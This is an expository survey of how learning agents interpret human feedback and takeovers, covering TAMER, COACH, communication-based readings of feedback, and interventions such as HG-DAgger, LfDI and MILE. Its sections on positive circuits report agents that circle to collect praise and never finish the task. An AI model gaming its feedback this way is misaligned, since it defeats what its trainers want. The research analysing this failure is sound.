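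Sophie's learning algorithm did not use the information about which object a score was for, and treated every score as a reward for her last action. If she had just put the eggs down in the wrong place and the participant then praised the bowl to get her to pick it up, the algorithm rewarded her for putting the eggs down. Many participants noticed that the object scores "did not seem to be working" and used them less as the session went on.

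Sophie also reacted late to negative scores. She gave no visible response when one arrived, and her behaviour often improved only when she started the task again. Thomaz and colleagues suspected that some participants thought she was ignoring them and stopped sending negative scores, which might help explain why about 70% of all scores were positive. They planned to let her undo an action straight after a negative score, for example by putting down what she had just picked up. The trainer would then see which action she had linked to the score and could correct her if it was the wrong one.

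TAMER's delay density doesn't account for feedback given in anticipation of an action. Suppose the owner of the delivery robot sees it drifting and presses "no" 0.3 seconds before it swerves. The window from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the press covers 0.5 to 0.9 seconds before the swerve, so all the blame goes to what the robot was doing then. A designer could extend the density to cover the near future and have the program wait for the next few actions before assigning blame. The swerve would then receive blame for the early "no". But an ordinary late "no", sent after the swerve, would also assign blame to the braking and the steering back, which is the error the density was meant to prevent.

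To avoid this, the program would have to distinguish warnings from complaints, but the button press is the same for both. A separate button for guidance would help if people remembered to use it. Even then, adjusting the timing would not always match guidance to the right action, because guidance may refer to an action Sophie never takes. If a participant praises the bowl to get Sophie to pick it up and she picks up the spoon instead, the praise doesn't apply to anything she did.

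## Whether a human's "no" is a reward, a verdict, a comparison or a message

Suppose the delivery robot's program correctly matches every button press to the action the owner had in mind. The robot backs away from the front door, the owner presses "no", and the program assigns −1 to backing away. The program can still learn the wrong behavior, because what it learns also depends on how it interprets the −1. Designers have interpreted such signals in four ways.

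| Reading | What the "no" means | What silence means |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Backing away cost a point, which later points can make up for | Zero points |
| Verdict | Backing away is wrong here | Nothing, or a neutral verdict |
| Comparison | Backing away is worse than what the robot usually does here | About as good as usual |
| Message | The behaviour the owner wants probably doesn't include backing away here | It depends on the owner's habits |

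If the robot had only one choice to make, all four readings would lead it to back away less. They lead to different behaviour when it makes several choices in a row, or when its behaviour changes during training.

### A reward to add up

If the robot treats the owner's signals as rewards, it looks for the behaviour that earns the highest discounted total of them. This works best when the owner knows the goal but not the best route. The owner can send −1 for every step except the one that reaches the door, and a robot with a high discount factor will work out the shortest route itself. If a van later blocks the pavement, the same scores lead it to another route. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) describe this as the main attraction of a learner that looks far ahead.

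Few people give feedback like this. Suppose the owner presses "yes" (+1) whenever the robot moves towards the door, but presses "no" (−1) only about half the time when it backs away, so that backing away costs 0.5 on average. The robot is one step from the door. If it goes in, it gets +1 and the attempt ends. If it backs away, returns, and keeps doing this forever, its return is

$$-0.5 + \gamma - 0.5\gamma^2 + \gamma^3 - \dots = \frac{\gamma - 0.5}{1-\gamma^2}$$

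The loop's return is 0.39 with $\gamma = 0.7$, 2.1 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 24.6 with $\gamma = 0.99$. Going in is worth 1, so looping has the higher return once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.82. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the owner would have to give more than 24 points for the last step to get the robot to go in. With $\gamma = 1$, the loop's return has no limit, so no reward for finishing is large enough.

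Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. A circuit is a sequence of actions that brings the learner back to where it started, and it is positive if its feedback adds up to more than zero.

The robot's loop exists because the owner lets half of its mistakes pass, and real trainers are often generous too. About 70% of the scores that Sophie, the simulated baker, received were positive. In interviews, some of her trainers said she would learn better from positive feedback, and Thomaz and colleagues suggested that people may also feel bad about punishing an agent they treat as a social being. Of the 46 people Knox and Stone studied who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more positive feedback than negative, and one gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more praise than punishment.

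To test how much this matters, Knox and Stone used the feedback of nineteen Mountain Car trainers to build a fixed model of each person's responses. A reinforcement learner then practised on each model for 4,000 attempts at various discount factors. At $\gamma = 1$, it ended up with the worst possible performance on all nineteen models, failing to reach the hilltop within the 400-step limit. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the same happened on eighteen. The learners at $\gamma = 1$ had driven well at first but got worse with practice, and the five that Knox and Stone watched were all going in circles.

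These trainers had taught an agent that didn't look ahead, so they'd had no chance to adapt to one that did. In a second experiment, 42 people trained an agent live in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. The agent used a new program, VI-TAMER, which learned a model of the trainer's feedback and planned with a complete map of the maze. It updated the value of every square about 40 times per move, so Knox and Stone could attribute failures to its objective rather than to poor planning. Each trainer got an agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1.

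Success fell as the discount factor rose. The difference in success between discount factors of 0 and 1 was significant (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not. At every discount factor, the agents that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than the agents that did. Positive circuits would explain this pattern, which would be surprising if praise simply reflected good performance. After training, 35 of the 42 feedback models contained at least one positive circuit.

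Some trainers seem to have adapted by punishing more. Most trainers in the groups with discount factors of 0.99 and 1 gave more punishment than praise, and one trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. But half of the trainers who gave mostly negative feedback still created a positive circuit.

### Letting the task continue after the goal

A positive circuit yields more reward than finishing because the praise stops once the agent reaches the goal. Knox and Stone therefore changed the maze so that the agent experienced the goal as a move back to the start, with more feedback to come. The same change would help the delivery robot. If the path to the door has four steps, repeating it yields +1 per step, while the loop at the door averages only 0.25 per step.

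The trainer's overall generosity also stops mattering when the task never ends, because adding 0.5 to every signal raises the return of every behaviour by $0.5/(1-\gamma)$, or 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and leaves their ranking unchanged. In a task that ends, the same bonus favours behaviours that take longer.

Knox and Stone repeated the experiment with this version of the maze and analysed results from 107 trainers. Success no longer declined as the discount factor rose from 0 to 0.99. The share of fully successful agents was highest at 0.99, but not significantly higher than at the lower values.

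The far-sighted agents had also learned something about the goal itself. Knox and Stone took the successfully trained agents and blocked the best route two squares below the goal. Nine of the 19 agents with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way within 100 moves. Only one of 14 did at 0.9, and none did at lower values. Knox and Stone also tried starting the agents from each of ten squares off the usual route, and 18 of the 19 agents at 0.99 reached the goal from all ten. Agents with different discount factors may have explored different parts of the maze during training, so foresight may not explain the whole difference.

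This success depended on a maze small enough for the program to update every square constantly. Knox and Stone also gave the agent a planner that mostly updated squares near its current position, as a program for a larger problem would have to. With that planner, the agent needed 272 moves on average to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 with the full planner. They suspected that positive feedback was again the cause. Every square started with a value of 0, so nearby squares where the agent had received some praise had higher values than squares it had never visited, and the agent stayed where it was.

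Knox and Stone's last experiment added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. The pit stopped trainers from getting the agent to the goal just by punishing everything, because constant punishment would now drive the agent into the pit as the quickest way out. Each of 59 people trained an agent with either the full or the local planner, in a task that either ended or continued. The full planner did better on all three of Knox and Stone's measures in the continuing task than in the ending one. In the ending task, it reached the goal a tenth as often as the local planner. Knox and Stone attributed this to the local planner being worse at finding the positive circuits, which suggests that a weaker planner can do better when its objective is wrong.

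Knox and Stone recommended that current applications use learners that don't look ahead, and that researchers work on far-sighted learning in continuing tasks.

### A verdict on the action

A learner that doesn't look ahead treats each signal as a verdict on one action. TAMER works this way because it picks the action with the best predicted response, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0. The robot at the door then compares +1 for going in with −0.5 for backing away and goes in, ignoring the praise it could earn by coming back.

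The verdict reading works best when the trainer knows the right action in every situation and is willing to teach it. The learner only has to predict a number from examples, which is much easier than estimating long-term returns. But the trainer has to teach every part of the behaviour, and the learner has little guidance when circumstances change. None of Knox and Stone's agents with a discount factor of 0 found a way round the blocked route.

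Verdicts also cause trouble if the trainer's standards change. MacGlashan and colleagues set up a case in which TAMER consistently unlearned a behavior it had learned. They wanted a TurtleBot to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They taught it to stay by sending many rewards in quick succession, which the program added up into one large signal. Then they taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

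For example, suppose that with both objects in view, TAMER predicts feedback of 4 for staying and 3 for moving forward, so it stays. The trainer sends a single +1 to mean that staying is still right. TAMER treats it as a new rating of staying and moves its prediction halfway from 4 towards 1, to 2.5. Moving forward now has the higher prediction, so TAMER switches to it.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed this case to expose the weakness, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises. But trainers may well give weaker praise once a learner has improved, and a program that treats signals as fixed verdicts can then count that praise as criticism.

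### A comparison with current behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues argued that trainers judge an action relative to what the learner usually does. To test this, they asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without stepping on green ones. They told participants that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task from earlier training. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

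After each step, participants rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50, labelled from a mild electric shock and scolding to praise and treats. They trained the dog for three attempts. In the first two, it behaved as its description suggested. In the third, every dog took the longer route. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the three groups' ratings for the first step of that third attempt, which was the same for every dog.

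People praised or punished the same step depending on the dog's earlier behaviour. The average rating was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright, and −10.8 if it had been good. The positive result was the weakest of the three (one-sided p < 0.05), but the ratings for bad dogs differed clearly from those for the other two groups.

Advantages, which compare an action with the learner's average behaviour, predict a change of sign like this one. Suppose walking through the green squares has an expected return of 0, the longer route 6, and the shortest permitted route 10. Each dog takes its usual route 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time.

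| Dog's usual route | Average return | Advantage of the longer route | Average rating in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the green squares ("bad") | 0.8 | +5.2 | +9.8 |
| Longer route ("alright") | 5.9 | +0.1 | −18.3 |
| Shortest permitted route ("good") | 9.3 | −3.3 | −10.8 |

The feedback has the same sign as the advantage for the bad and good dogs, but not for the alright dogs. An alright dog that takes its usual route is doing about as well as usual, so its advantage is close to zero and a trainer who rated advantages would leave the slider near the middle. Instead, the participants punished these dogs at least as much as the good dogs that had got worse. They may have lost patience with a dog that had made the same mistake in two earlier attempts and hadn't learned from their feedback. So the experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's past behaviour,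 but weaker evidence that it measures the advantage.

If people rated advantages, their feedback would fit three strategies that MacGlashan and colleagues consider useful for training. Trainers would praise a step towards better behaviour and later punish the same step when the learner can do better. They would give stronger feedback for bigger changes in behaviour. Their praise would fade as the learner adopts an action, because an action the learner always takes has zero advantage.

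The evidence on fading praise is mixed. MacGlashan and colleagues cite several studies in which trainers gave less feedback over time, though this could also be due to fatigue. Thomaz and colleagues expected the same with Sophie, but found that people gave more feedback per action over the first three quarters of the session. They thought this was because the trainers had realized their feedback was working.

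COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues based on this reading, follows from a standard result about policies. If $\rho$ is the learner's expected return and $d(s)$ is how often it visits state $s$ (counting later visits less), the direction in which to change the policy's parameters is

$$\nabla_\theta \rho = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)$$

A learner can't try every action at once, so it samples them. Each action comes up with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, and dividing by that probability stops frequent actions from counting too much. With the trainer's signal $f$ in place of $Q$, the update is

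$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

If $f$ equals the action value, the update goes in the right direction on average. This remains true if the trainer subtracts the same amount for every action in a state. The action probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero and the subtracted amount cancels out. Subtracting the value of the state turns $f$ into the advantage. The trainer then estimates values so the learner doesn't have to, and the learner converges to a policy that no small change would improve.

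The guarantee depends on the trainer judging each action by what the learner will actually do next, which is a demanding assumption. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer can't see the policy and has to estimate it by watching. If a dog takes the first step of the best route but usually wanders onto the green squares afterwards, that step may deserve little praise, but many trainers would praise it anyway.

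However, COACH can be useful without perfect advantages. Any positive signal makes an action more likely, so a single reward for staying still would strengthen that behaviour in the TurtleBot. If the trainer stops responding when the robot behaves as usual, the policy doesn't change.

### A message about the behaviour the trainer wants

An owner gives a dog a biscuit for walking towards the house. If the dog treats the biscuit as a reward, it learns that walking towards the house earns biscuits. If it treats the biscuit as a message, it learns that its owner wants it to go to the house. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested which kind of learner people expect to be teaching.

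Thirty-nine people trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine squares. The dog had to go from the bottom left corner to a door at the top right by walking up the left side and along the top, avoiding the garden in the other four squares. Participants saw 24 different dogs make one move each, covering every possible move, and rated each move on a scale from a shock to treats. The instructions described the two halves of the scale as equally strong.

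One possible loop goes up twice, right once, down twice through the garden, and left to the starting square. Four of these moves are correct, including the one that leaves the garden, and two are wrong. A trainer who gives +1 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one therefore gives the dog a net reward of +2 per lap. To cancel this out, each punishment would have to be twice as strong as each reward. On a scale from −1 to 1, participants' ratings for the loop added up to +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 gave it a positive total.

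Generous ratings don't explain these loops. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed the data and found that the ratings averaged −0.03, almost exactly neutral. An even-handed trainer can still create a loop with net positive reward, because a learner that makes a mistake can earn praise for correcting it.

The message reading avoids this problem because repeated praise gives the learner more evidence but no extra gain. The learner starts with a probability for each target policy $\pi^*$ that the trainer might have in mind, and updates these probabilities after each signal:

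$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

The last factor describes how the learner expects a trainer with that target to respond. Once a dog is nearly certain that its owner wants it to go to the door, it goes there, and another lap through the garden would gain it nothing.

This reading works best when the learner has a good idea of how its trainer teaches, but trainers differ. When Ho and colleagues first grouped participants by their ratings in 2015, 17 had rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 had used what Ho and colleagues call state training, rewarding the dog for being on an allowed square even when it was walking along the path away from the door. Twelve of these 17 had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand, so most understood the goal. They may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path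 before teaching it where to go.

State training can mislead learners under several readings. If a dog reads the signals as reward, it can collect praise by walking back and forth on the path. If it reads them as verdicts, it may have no reason to prefer one direction to the other. A dog that reads them as messages can do better, but only if it considers state training possible. Suppose it thinks its owner is equally likely to mean "stay on the path" or "go to the door", and that the owner would praise a step away from the door 90% of the time in the first case and 10% of the time in the second. Praise for one such step raises the probability of "stay on the path" to 90%. A dog that hadn't considered that possibility would take the same praise as evidence that the door was somewhere else.

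Policy Shaping, an algorithm that Griffith and colleagues published in 2013, also treats feedback as evidence about the right policy, according to MacGlashan and colleagues. (It has nothing to do with the training strategy of the same name, in which trainers praise an improvement and later punish it.) The calculation is short if the trainer judges each action correctly with probability $C$, independently each time, and the action is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand. After $n$ more "yes" presses than "no" presses, Bayes' rule gives

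$$P(\text{action is right}) = \frac{C^n}{C^n + (1-C)^n}$$

With $C = 0.8$, one "no" lowers the probability from 50% to 20%, and a second lowers it to about 6%. A "yes" and a "no" cancel out. The strength of a signal doesn't matter, so weaker praise can't make an action look worse.

But this calculation assumes that the trainer always judges actions against the same target. The people who praised the formerly bad dogs for taking the longer route wanted them to take the shortest one eventually. After their "yes", a learner using this rule would assign an 80% probability to the longer route being what they wanted, and the later "no" would only bring it back to 50%.

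### What silence means

Trainers don't respond to every action, so a learner also needs a way to interpret silence. The original TAMER ignores it, while VI-TAMER updates at every step and treats an action that drew no response as an example of zero feedback. Neither approach accounts for the trainer's habits.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) introduced two algorithms that treat feedback as communication whose meaning depends on both the behaviour the trainer wants and the trainer's teaching strategy. Silence from a trainer who mostly rewards good actions suggests a mistake, while silence from one who mostly punishes errors suggests approval.

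Suppose an owner praises 80% of the robot's correct actions and punishes only 10% of its incorrect ones. Silence then follows 20% of correct actions and 90% of incorrect ones. If the robot initially gave its action a 50% chance of being correct, silence lowers that probability to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. If the owner instead praises 10% of correct actions and punishes 80% of incorrect ones, silence raises it to about 82%. If the owner responds equally often to both kinds of action, silence leaves the probability unchanged.

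The robot can learn how its owner tends to give feedback. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, SABL, one of Loftin and colleagues' two algorithms, includes adjustable estimates of how often a trainer gives explicit praise or punishment. If an owner has pressed "yes" after many correct actions and almost never pressed "no", the robot can start to treat silence as a mild "no". But the owner may also be silent because they have gone to answer the phone, and a robot that doesn't allow for this will treat everything it did in the meantime as wrong.

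### The argument that human feedback is not reward

Experiments on positive circuits support a broader argument about what people mean by their feedback. It has four premises:

1. A learner that treats feedback as reward chooses the behaviour that collects the most of it.
2. If the feedback contains a positive circuit and finishing the task ends the feedback, a learner that looks far enough ahead may circle instead of finishing.
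3. Most people's feedback contains positive circuits.
4. People who intended their feedback as reward would avoid creating positive circuits, or remove them once they noticed the learner circling.

The conclusion is that people don't intend their feedback as reward. The first three premises alone support a more practical conclusion, that designers shouldn't give human feedback to a far-sighted reward maximizer in a task that ends.

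The practical conclusion is well supported but narrower than it may sound. Knox and Stone trained far-sighted agents successfully on the same kind of feedback once they let the task continue, so human feedback can work as reward in some settings, whatever people mean by it. MacGlashan and colleagues also mention two earlier successes, with a prosthetic arm and an agent in an online chat room. The evidence that most people create positive circuits comes largely from small grids, and people might give feedback differently in richer tasks.

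The claim about what people would do if they meant their feedback as reward is easier to dispute. Someone might want to motivate a dog with biscuits and not notice the loop. To notice it, they would have to add up the feedback over six moves. In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, each dog made only one move, so nobody saw a dog exploit the loop.

Ho and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They asked participants whether a dog would prefer certain sequences of punishments and rewards to nothing, and 35 of 39 said it would prefer two scoldings and four praises. By comparing such answers with each person's ratings, the 2019 analysis found that 36 of the 39 had "knowingly" created at least one positive circuit. But "knowingly" is too strong, because participants could know that a dog would like a sequence described to them without noticing that their own feedback offered it.

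A second experiment in the 2015 paper was closer to real training. Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog, whose moves they had programmed in advance, over eight simulated days. The dog improved, performed perfectly on days six and seven, and then walked the garden loop on day eight. Participants still gave the loop +0.67 on average, but only 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total. Rewards for correct moves had also shrunk over the days, which is some evidence that people cut back on rewards as training goes on, as they might if they were managing incentives. The decline also partly fits the comparison reading, but under that reading praise for a dog that already performs perfectly should have fallen to zero, and it did not.

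The dog walked the loop only once, so the experiment doesn't show what people would do if it kept circling. The 2019 paper addresses this with learners that responded to the feedback, some by maximizing reward and others by inferring the target behaviour. Ho and colleagues concluded from all their experiments that people have a strong bias towards using feedback as communication. Knox and Stone's results suggest that the bias isn't fixed, since most of their trainers gave more punishment than praise when the agent looked far ahead.

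In 2019, Ho and colleagues tested whether including scolding and praise in the scale might encourage people to communicate, since both are already forms of communication. They gave 40 new participants a purely physical scale of shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and another 40 a purely verbal one. By the same measure as before, 36 people with the physical scale and 35 with the verbal one created a positive circuit. The wording evidently didn't cause the positive circuits, though the result doesn't rule out that people in both groups had simply overlooked the loop.

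There is good evidence that people often communicate through feedback, but it doesn't show that they never mean it as an incentive. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone called people's feedback signals "human reward" but said the name might have to change if the signals turned out not to work like reward in reinforcement learning.

Observers also seem to think that the message matters when people punish other people. Mott and Solomon (2025) studied punishments directed at a person or at an action. When the recipient had mistaken one kind for the other, laypeople predicted the recipient's future behaviour based on what the recipient believed, not on the actual kind of punishment. These predictions don't show how people actually behave after punishment. There is less doubt with a program, because its designer chooses how it interprets a "no", and it learns accordingly,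 whatever the trainer meant.

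## Tracing takeovers and corrections back to the earlier mistake

A delivery robot rolling along the pavement turns its wheels slightly towards the road. It drifts for a second and a half, and at the kerb its owner grabs the joystick and steers it back to the middle. This takeover demonstrates what to do at the kerb, but not what the robot should have done earlier, when it made the mistake of turning its wheels.

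### Learning only from the recovery

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's actions. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, uses recordings of the expert doing the task. But small errors lead the learner into situations the expert never got into, where it has nothing to copy and makes larger errors. An older algorithm, DAgger, lets the learner act and records what the expert would do in the situations that result. At each step, the machine carries out either the learner's action or the expert's, chosen at random with weighted odds.

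People steer badly under this arrangement, as Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, pointed out. A driver whose steering only sometimes has an effect experiences something like lag in the controls and may overcorrect. In their human-gated version, the human watches the learner, takes over when it enters an unsafe situation, and keeps full control until handing it back. Let $g(x_t)$ be 1 while the human has control and 0 otherwise. The data from round $i$ are then

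$$\mathcal{D}_i = \{(o_t,\ \pi_H(x_t)) : g(x_t) = 1\},$$

where $o_t$ is what the learner observed and $\pi_H(x_t)$ is what the human did. After each round, the learner retrains on all the data so far.

Kelly and colleagues taught a car to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road, both in simulation and with a real car among simulated obstacles. Every method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 expert actions, then added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or further cloning, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner had control more often. Kelly and colleagues suspected that the apparent lag had made the drivers steer worse.

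HG-DAgger's new data leave out everything the learner did on its own. After the incident at the kerb, the robot has examples of steering hard away from the road, but none of correcting a slight drift. It may learn to steer away at the kerb but keep drifting towards it until the owner happens to take over sooner. Kelly and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not suit tasks in which the human can't quickly spot danger and react.

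A late takeover could also distort HG-DAgger's estimate of risk. The learner is a group of neural networks, and the disagreement among them serves as a measure of doubt. The program records this measure at each takeover and sets the danger threshold to the average of the last quarter of the records. If the owner always takes over at the kerb, the threshold reflects the robot's doubt at the kerb, which is probably higher than when the drift began.

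### Blaming the moments before a takeover

Spencer and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a robot should also learn from what it did before a takeover. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes their method, Expert Intervention Learning. States in which the human let the robot continue count as good. Bad states begin shortly before the takeover, because people react late. They end shortly before the human hands back control, because the first part of the intervention still passes through undesirable states. The program learns a cost that separates good states from bad ones, then trains the policy to keep this cost low while copying the human's actions.

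It is hard to decide how far back "shortly before" should reach. Suppose the robot makes ten decisions a second. In the three seconds before the takeover, it slowed for a pedestrian for one second, turned its wheels towards the road for half a second, and rolled towards the kerb for the remaining 1.5 seconds.

| Steps marked bad | Slowing for the pedestrian | Turning the wheels | Rolling towards the kerb |
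|---|---|---|---|
| Last 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Last 20 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Last 30 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The trade-off between narrow and wide windows is the same as with button presses. But with takeovers, a window that is too short can also label the mistake as good, if the program treats everything outside the window as good. The 30-step window puts a third of the blame on slowing for a pedestrian, which the robot should keep doing. The 20-step window fits this takeover, but the next one might come half a second or five seconds after the mistake, because a supervisor may be distracted or may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

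More data can dilute the blame wrongly placed on harmless actions, as with Deep TAMER's wide window. But early in training, takeovers are so frequent that much of what the robot does falls inside some window.

### Comparing stretches of behaviour

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) presents a method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), that compares whole stretches of behaviour instead of labelling each step. The program then infers which actions account for the difference.

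They assume that the supervisor has an internal cost $c^*(s,a)$ for each action and takes over when the total over the last $w$ steps exceeds a tolerance threshold $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i) > \alpha$$

Suppose a drifting robot's successive steps incur penalties of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. A supervisor whose threshold for the total penalty is 0.5 takes over at the third step, when the total reaches 0.6. A supervisor with a threshold of 2 takes over at the sixth step, when the total reaches 2.1.

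The program doesn't know these costs, but the supervisor can rate the threshold after each takeover or after all the data have been collected. A rating of 1 means the robot had made a minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown. A 2 means it had made a serious one, such as one that would lead to a crash within ten steps. A 3 means only immediate action could save the attempt, and a 4 means it was already too late.

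Two stretches of equal length can now be ranked. If stretch $i$ ended in a takeover and stretch $j$ did not, the cost of $i$ was above $\alpha_i$ and the cost of $j$ was at most $\alpha_j$, so $i$ had the higher cost whenever $\alpha_i \ge \alpha_j$. A takeover at threshold 1 and an undisturbed stretch at threshold 3 can't be ranked this way, so the program learns nothing from that pair.

For pairs it can rank, the program fits a learned cost $c$ with the formula that reward models use for human preferences:

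$$P(i \text{ costs more than } j) = \frac{e^{\sum c_i}}{e^{\sum c_i} + e^{\sum c_j}}, \qquad L_{\text{pref}} = -\ln P$$

Two short stretches show how this locates a mistake. In the first, the robot slows for a pedestrian and then turns towards the road, and the owner takes over. In the second, it slows for a pedestrian and drives on steadily. All learned costs start at 0, so $P$ is 0.5. With a step size of 1, one update raises the cost of the turn by 0.5 and lowers the cost of steady driving by 0.5. The cost of slowing does not change, because slowing adds the same amount to both sums. But if rolling towards the kerb always follows the turn, the two get equal blame, as speed and nearness to the edge did for the household robot.

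Comparisons fix only differences in cost. Adding 5 to the cost of every step would change none of the probabilities above. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a second term, which uses the states where the human was in control. The program takes the human's action $a^*$, disturbs it by a random amount $\epsilon$, and trains the cost to equal the size of the disturbance:

$$L_{\text{cost}} = \beta L_{\text{pref}} + \big(c(s, a^*+\epsilon) - \lVert\epsilon\rVert\big)^2 + \lambda_c\lVert\theta_c\rVert^2$$

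The last term keeps the cost model's parameters small. The policy then trains on

$$L_\pi = c(s,\pi(s))^2 + \lVert\pi(s)-a^*\rVert^2 + \lambda_\pi\lVert\theta_\pi\rVert^2.$$

The second term trains the robot to copy the human and applies only where the human acted, while the first applies everywhere, including the moment when the robot turned its wheels.

### What the delayed takeovers did to learning

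Zhu and colleagues tested how much late takeovers matter using a simulated humanoid. A program played the supervisor because the humanoid is too hard for a person to control. They trained HG-DAgger on three sets of expert data of equal size that differed in how late the takeovers came on average. It earned an average reward of 4165 with low delay, 3714 with average delay and 3343 with high delay. The drop of about 20% from low to high delay can't come from a shortage of examples. Late takeovers provide worse examples for a method that learns only from the recovery.

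Humans supervised three simulated driving tasks. The table gives the share of attempts that ended early because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Spencer's method | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| LfDI | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

On the highway, cars trained with LfDI travelled 928 units on average, those trained with HG-DAgger 510 and those trained with Spencer's method 130. The cars trained with Spencer's method were the fastest, and all of them crashed or left the road. Zhu and colleagues think the method failed because it treated driving without a takeover as good, even when the takeover was just late. They ran the method themselves, on data with longer delays than it was designed for. They tried windows of 5 and 30 steps, found that marking all 30 steps as bad worked poorly,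 and settled on counting only states outside the 30-step window as good.

LfDI has a large advantage in only one of the three tasks, the highway, where it also had the most data, over 2,200 takeovers. At the intersection, it completed the turn about as often as HG-DAgger. Part of the highway result came from extra attempts without a supervisor, in which the program automatically rated crashes 4. LfDI's highway rate (lower is better) rose from 0.34 to 0.50 without those attempts, and to 0.58 when Zhu and colleagues replaced the supervisors' own ratings with the thresholds the supervisors had been asked to aim for. Both are still well below HG-DAgger's 0.85. Dropping the term based on disturbed human actions raised the rate to 0.99, so the comparisons were useless without that term.

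### Is tolerance the same as lateness?

Zhu and colleagues use one number, $\alpha$, both for a supervisor who tolerates small errors and for one who isn't paying attention. Both take over late, but when they don't take over, it means different things. Suppose one owner watches closely and deliberately waits until a drift looks serious. If she doesn't take over, she saw the robot's driving and found it tolerable. Another owner would object to the slightest drift but is reading his phone. If he doesn't take over, the robot may have made serious errors that he didn't notice. LfDI's inference that an undisturbed stretch cost at most $\alpha_j$ therefore holds only for the first owner.

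The ratings measure severity, not the delay between the mistake and the takeover. A supervisor of a fast car may take over within half a second and still rate the situation 3, while a supervisor of a slow robot could be ten seconds late and rate it 1. A program therefore can't use the rating to work out how many seconds to go back in the log to find the mistake.

The humanoid test doesn't separate the two kinds of lateness either, because the supervising program took over when accumulated error passed a threshold. A cleaner test would keep the threshold fixed and postpone every takeover by a set number of steps. HG-DAgger would probably be affected in much the same way, since its examples would again begin too late, but methods that infer costs from silence might not be. Zhu and colleagues' human supervisors were late in both ways, sometimes missing an error and sometimes seeing it but waiting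 for the car to recover.

It is also unclear whether people step in later or sooner as a robot improves. Zhu and colleagues raised the threshold during training, assuming that people come to trust a better policy with small errors. But Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) report in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* that people in their earlier study tended to correct a robot sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when it seemed more competent.

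### Why people step in when they do

A program could also learn from takeovers by modelling the decision behind them. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, assume that a person compares their own action with what they expect the robot to do next. Let $Q$ be the value of an action, $a_h$ the person's own choice, $\hat\pi$ the policy they think the robot follows, and $k$ the effort of taking over. The probability of a takeover is then

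$$P(\text{takeover}) = \Phi\big(Q(s,a_h) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi}[Q(s,a)] - k\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Korkmaz and Bıyık's example is a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. Suppose the effort is 1. If the jar is glass, the person's action might be better by 2, and the probability of a takeover is $\Phi(1)$, or 84%. If it's plastic and the difference is only 0.5, the probability is 31%.

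Under this model, the absence of a takeover is also evidence. If the robot passes close to the glass jar and the person does nothing, they probably expected it to behave about as well as they would have. On a real robot arm fitting an octagonal block through a hole, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while the other imitation methods performed poorly. In a study with ten people, MILE predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network. The simulated results are weaker evidence, because the simulated supervisors took over according to MILE's own model.

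MILE uses only the current state. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that this leaves out people who wait to see whether the robot recovers. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found signs that such waiting is common. They recorded eight people supervising a simulated arm on three tasks for about 200,000 steps. The robot's actions were hardly worse at takeovers than at other times, but over the steps before a takeover it had stopped making progress. The mistake behind such a takeover may therefore be a whole stretch of unproductive actions rather than any single one.

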